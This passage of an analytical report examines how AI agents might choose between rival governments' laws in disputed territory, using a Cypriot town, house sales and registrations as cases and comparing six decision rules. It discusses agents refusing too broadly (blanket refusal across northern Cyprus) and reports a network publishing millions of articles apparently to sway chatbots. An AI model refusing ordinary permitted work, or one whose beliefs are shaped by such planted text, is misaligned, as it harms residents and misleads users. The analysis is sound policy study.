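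Kolt and colleagues suggest identifying the jurisdiction from real-time location data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a governing law. In Lapithos, even the location data can be inconsistent. ISO has no country code for the northern administration, so software that converts coordinates into ISO codes would probably return Cyprus. But telephone numbers there start with Turkey's country code, and a map that draws borders by control may show a separate territory. An engineer who picked one of these sources for convenience could take a side without noticing.

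Kolt and colleagues also call for tests of whether systems determine jurisdiction accurately. Lawfare's workshop report notes that many tests of legal AI are tied to one jurisdiction. Anyone writing a test for disputed territory must first decide whose law to treat as correct.

### Agreeing on a text in advance

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that states themselves designate the treaties an AI agent must follow. The agent would carry out its principal's instructions but refuse any action that breached a designated treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes how the agent would reflect on possible treaty issues before acting, and objects that the underlying models are probabilistic. An agent might therefore approve a plan on one run and reject it on the next. For disputes about what a treaty means, Maas and Olasunkanmi consider both the ordinary international rules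 for interpreting treaties and special arbitrators set up by the treaty.

North and South could use such a treaty without settling who owns the town. They might agree that agents may register births and order medicine there, and that neither government can cite these acts as evidence for its claim. But both governments would have to sign the treaty first. The proposal also focuses on agents that states deploy and sets private ones aside, so it would not yet cover the London property service. And a people without a state of its own, such as the Sahrawis, might have no say in the treaty's terms.

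*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, includes a suggestion for constitutional crises that O'Keefe and colleagues quote. When the law is truly ambiguous, military AI systems could obey their best interpretation of it, or stay out of the crisis and leave it to the human military. Staying out would still favor whichever side had more human soldiers.

### What developers have published

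Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable laws and ranks rules in a "chain of command". The chain puts OpenAI's rules above a deployer's instructions, and a deployer's above a user's. It can settle a disagreement between the London property service and the couple, but it does not rank the Republic of Cyprus or the northern administration. The phrase "applicable laws" does not specify whose laws apply. On contested political topics, OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views fairly.

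Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Kolt and colleagues report that the original drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and that the new one no longer incorporates such legal texts. Anthropic includes the rule of law and legitimate authority among the many values Claude should weigh. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions.

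Anthropic discusses legitimacy in most detail when explaining which attempts to gain power Claude should refuse to help. It asks whether people gain power by a process widely recognised as fair, whether their power remains subject to checks, and whether they act openly. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as some of them might have done.

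These questions would work well against a general planning to seize North's parliament. They are less useful at Lapithos, where the northern administration exists because of an invasion but now holds competitive elections. Many recognised titles to territory, including those based on colonial treaties, would also fail the question about process. In these versions, neither company's document has a rule for choosing between two governments that claim the same place.

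An agent should refuse some orders no matter who gives them. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They also warn that systems that choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights law as a possible guide. Human rights law can rule out the worst orders from either claimant, but most land registrations and house sales don't involve such orders.

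### Six rules and two houses

The following comparison of six rules is this report's own analysis, not that of any of these researchers or companies. It applies each rule to the couple's request at Lapithos and to the homeowner's request to register her house with North. It assumes that North conquered the town, that she already owned the house, and that most states regard the town as South's.

| Rule | Buy the house at Lapithos? | Register the homeowner's house with North? |
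|---|---|---|
| Follow effective control | Yes | Yes |
| Follow recognised title | No, unless the displaced owner agrees | No |
| Follow the law the deployer names | No under English law, probably yes under Turkish law | Depends on the law named |
| Do only what every claimant permits | No, unless the displaced owner agrees | No, but leaving it unregistered breaks North's law |
| Weigh claimants by the probability that each is legitimate | No, with the numbers below | Yes, with the numbers below |
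| Serve inhabitants without consolidating a claim | No | Yes |

An agent that follows whichever authority has effective control needs up-to-date facts. A model trained before December 2024 would have learned that Bashar al-Assad governed Syria, so an agent built on it would need to check the news before filing anything in Damascus. During a battle, the news may be wrong. The rule also rewards conquest, because the agent would follow whoever took control of a territory by force.

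Following recognised title avoids that reward, but states may disagree about who has title. The recognised government may also be unable to act, for instance if South's engineers can't reach the town's pumps.

The law that a deployer names is easy to find out in advance, and customers know which company to complain to. But English and Turkish law would probably give opposite answers at Lapithos, because Turkey, unlike Britain, recognises the northern administration. A deployer could therefore choose the rules that govern its agent, as shipowners do when they register ships in Panama or Liberia. The seller and the displaced owner would have no say in that choice.

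The last rule extends the Namibia exception, which lets outsiders accept acts such as birth registrations for the sake of the inhabitants. I think its results are the most defensible in these two cases, but it requires the agent to know who owned each house before the conquest. The seller at Lapithos is an inhabitant too, and he may have lost a home in the south. I still put "No" in the table because the sale would transfer disputed land to outsiders and make it harder for the displaced owner to recover it.

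### How a new claimant gets a veto

The rule that looks safest of the six, doing only what every claimant permits, can leave the agent with nothing it may do when a new claimant appears. Suppose A permits acts 1, 2 and 3, and B permits acts 2, 3 and 4, so the agent may do 2 or 3. If C then asserts authority and permits only 4 and 5, no act has everyone's permission and the agent must stop, even though A and B still agree about 2 and 3.

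C didn't need police or a treaty to get this veto. Adding a claimant can shorten the list of permitted acts but never lengthen it. Existing claimants can also gain influence by forbidding more, because the strictest rule always prevails.

A developer could require new claimants to control some territory or have recognition from some states. This would exclude frivolous claims, but it would also make control or title a criterion again, and it could exclude indigenous authorities such as the Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs. Another option is to allow any act that most claimants permit. Acts 2, 3 and 4 have two permissions each and would be allowed, but counting claimants again rewards anyone who creates new ones.

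Requiring everyone's permission also assumes that doing nothing is always allowed, which is not true for the homeowner. The rule works better for vaccinating children, which both governments permit.

### Weighing claimants by probability

An agent could instead estimate how likely each claimant is to be the rightful authority, score each possible result, and choose the act with the highest expected score. Philosophers have proposed similar calculations for people who are unsure which moral theory is true.

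For the house at Lapithos, suppose the agent gives the Republic a probability of 0.9 and the northern administration 0.1. It scores the purchase at −100 if the Republic is the rightful authority, because the sale helps to deprive an owner of his land. It scores the purchase at +20 if the northern administration is, because the couple lawfully get a house. Refusing scores zero. The expected score of buying is

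0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88

so the agent refuses. With these scores, it would buy only if it gave the Republic a probability below one-sixth.

For the homeowner, suppose the agent gives South 0.8 and North 0.2. It scores disobeying the rightful government at −10 and her losing the house at −60, whichever government is legitimate:

- Registering with North: 0.8 × (−10) = −8
- Not registering: 0.2 × (−10) − 60 = −62

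The agent registers the house, although it thinks South is four times as likely to be legitimate. This is a strength of weighing, because the homeowner has much more at stake than South does. But suppose South declares that every registration gravely injures the nation, and the agent changes the score for disobeying South to −100. Registering now scores −80, so the agent refuses, even though South's claim to the town is no stronger than before.

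The probabilities are at least as hard to justify as the scores. They could come from several sources:

- **Counts of recognition.** These are public, but they partly measure alliances. By this method Palestine would have a much stronger claim to statehood than Taiwan.
- **Predicted court rulings.** Researchers can check these, but courts in Nicosia and in northern Cyprus would probably each uphold their own side's law, so choosing the court largely determines the probability.
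- **Surveys of experts.** Someone would have to decide which countries the experts came from.
- **The model's own estimate.** This might change with the language of the question.

Nobody can check whether a probability of 0.8 that a claimant is legitimate was about right, because no later event tests it the way the next day's weather tests a forecast. The calculation also assumes that only one claimant is legitimate. If two authorities can be legitimate at once, as Roughan argues, their probabilities need not add up to 1, and the agent may owe something to both.

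### One policy across millions of decisions

One solicitor who registers a house with North hardly weakens South's claim, but a model that handles most of the town's paperwork could weaken it more by doing the same.

Suppose the town has 10,000 house sales a year. Human lawyers disagree about the dispute and file 6,000 with North and 4,000 with South. Then agents that all follow effective control take over 80% of the work and file those 8,000 sales with North. If the remaining lawyers split their 2,000 as before, they file 1,200 with North and 800 with South. South's share falls from 40% to 8%, even though the lawyers' views and military control of the town haven't changed. The following year, an agent checking who controls the town would find that almost everyone uses North's register, partly because of what other agents had filed.

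Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to shape the law that governs them, and thinks this could make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change the interpretation that every law-following agent uses. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. This could work in the United States, but North and South would have to agree on which country's judges to draw from.

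Exact obedience at this scale could also remove some of the leniency that people in such places rely on. Lawfare's report warns that automated compliance can give force to rules that officials rarely enforced, even if legislators never wanted them enforced so strictly. If an agent applied the Taliban's ban on women aid workers when drawing up an Afghan clinic's rota, it would take the women off before any local official could choose not to enforce the ban.

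A developer could reduce these effects by using different policies in different agents, or by limiting how many registrations its agents file in a disputed area. Either would make the outcome partly arbitrary. An agent might file one homeowner's registration but refuse to file her neighbour's only because the quota had run out.

### Claimants who know the rule

Developers have good reasons to publish their rules, because users need to know what an agent will do, and people it harms need something to contest. But a published rule shows claimants how to benefit from it. If agents recognize whoever has effective control of a territory, an army would have a reason to seize the land office early. If agents follow the law the deployer names, governments can put pressure on deployers. If agents rely on a model's estimate of legitimacy, governments can try to influence the text it learns from. NewsGuard,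 a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that a pro-Russian network had published 3.6 million articles in a year, apparently to influence chatbots.

A government can exploit even the rule about serving inhabitants by tying a service people need to an act that strengthens its claim. In occupied parts of Ukraine, Russian authorities have required people to have a Russian passport to get medical care and pensions. An agent that helps an old woman apply for one may save her life, but it also adds to the number of Russian citizens whom Moscow says it must protect.

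An agent could ignore any change of control by force that happens after its rule is published. That would remove some of the reward for future conquests, but earlier conquerors would keep what they already held. Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to exploit, though claimants could still learn it by sending test requests. Ordinary residents, meanwhile, would not know why the agent had refused their requests.

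### Refusing, warning and asking a person

A refusal affects people differently. At Lapithos, the couple lose a holiday home and the seller loses a buyer, while the displaced owner keeps a better chance of recovering his land. The homeowner may lose the only house she has. If every agent declined every transaction in northern Cyprus, where several hundred thousand people live, this would harm people ordering spectacles as well as those selling disputed land. A cautious developer would have the same incentive to refuse too much as banks have under sanctions.

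The agent could take the milder step of warning the couple that the northern administration accepts the seller's deed but the Republic does not, and that they could face a lawsuit or prosecution if they buy. This protects buyers who have other choices, but it does nothing for the displaced owner if they buy anyway. A warning helps the homeowner less, because she probably knows the danger already. It could even harm her if North's police searched her phone and found a message saying that South was the lawful government.

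The agent could also refer the decision to a person. Lawfare's report discusses "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation limits an AI's role in favour of human judgment, for example when the system is uncertain. Human review is slow and expensive. If agents referred 10,000 requests a day and each request took ten minutes to review, the developer would need about 208 people working eight hours a day. Reviewers in California might know little about Cypriot land. Local reviewers would know much more, but they could be arrested for what they approved.

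Referral can also be discriminatory. Lawfare's report gives the example of a model that learns without instruction that men commit more violent crime, and so refuses a man's request that it would accept from a woman. In Cyprus, a model might treat a Turkish name as a sign of a disputed deed. Turkish Cypriots, including those who own their houses under both authorities' laws, would then wait longer for ordinary services.

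Residents need someone to complain to, whoever decides. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would link every agent to an identified legal person without publishing that person's name. With this registry, South could complain about a registration before knowing who was responsible for it. But someone has to run the registry and decide when to reveal a name. If South could get the homeowner's name by complaining, the homeowner might be safer filing the form herself.
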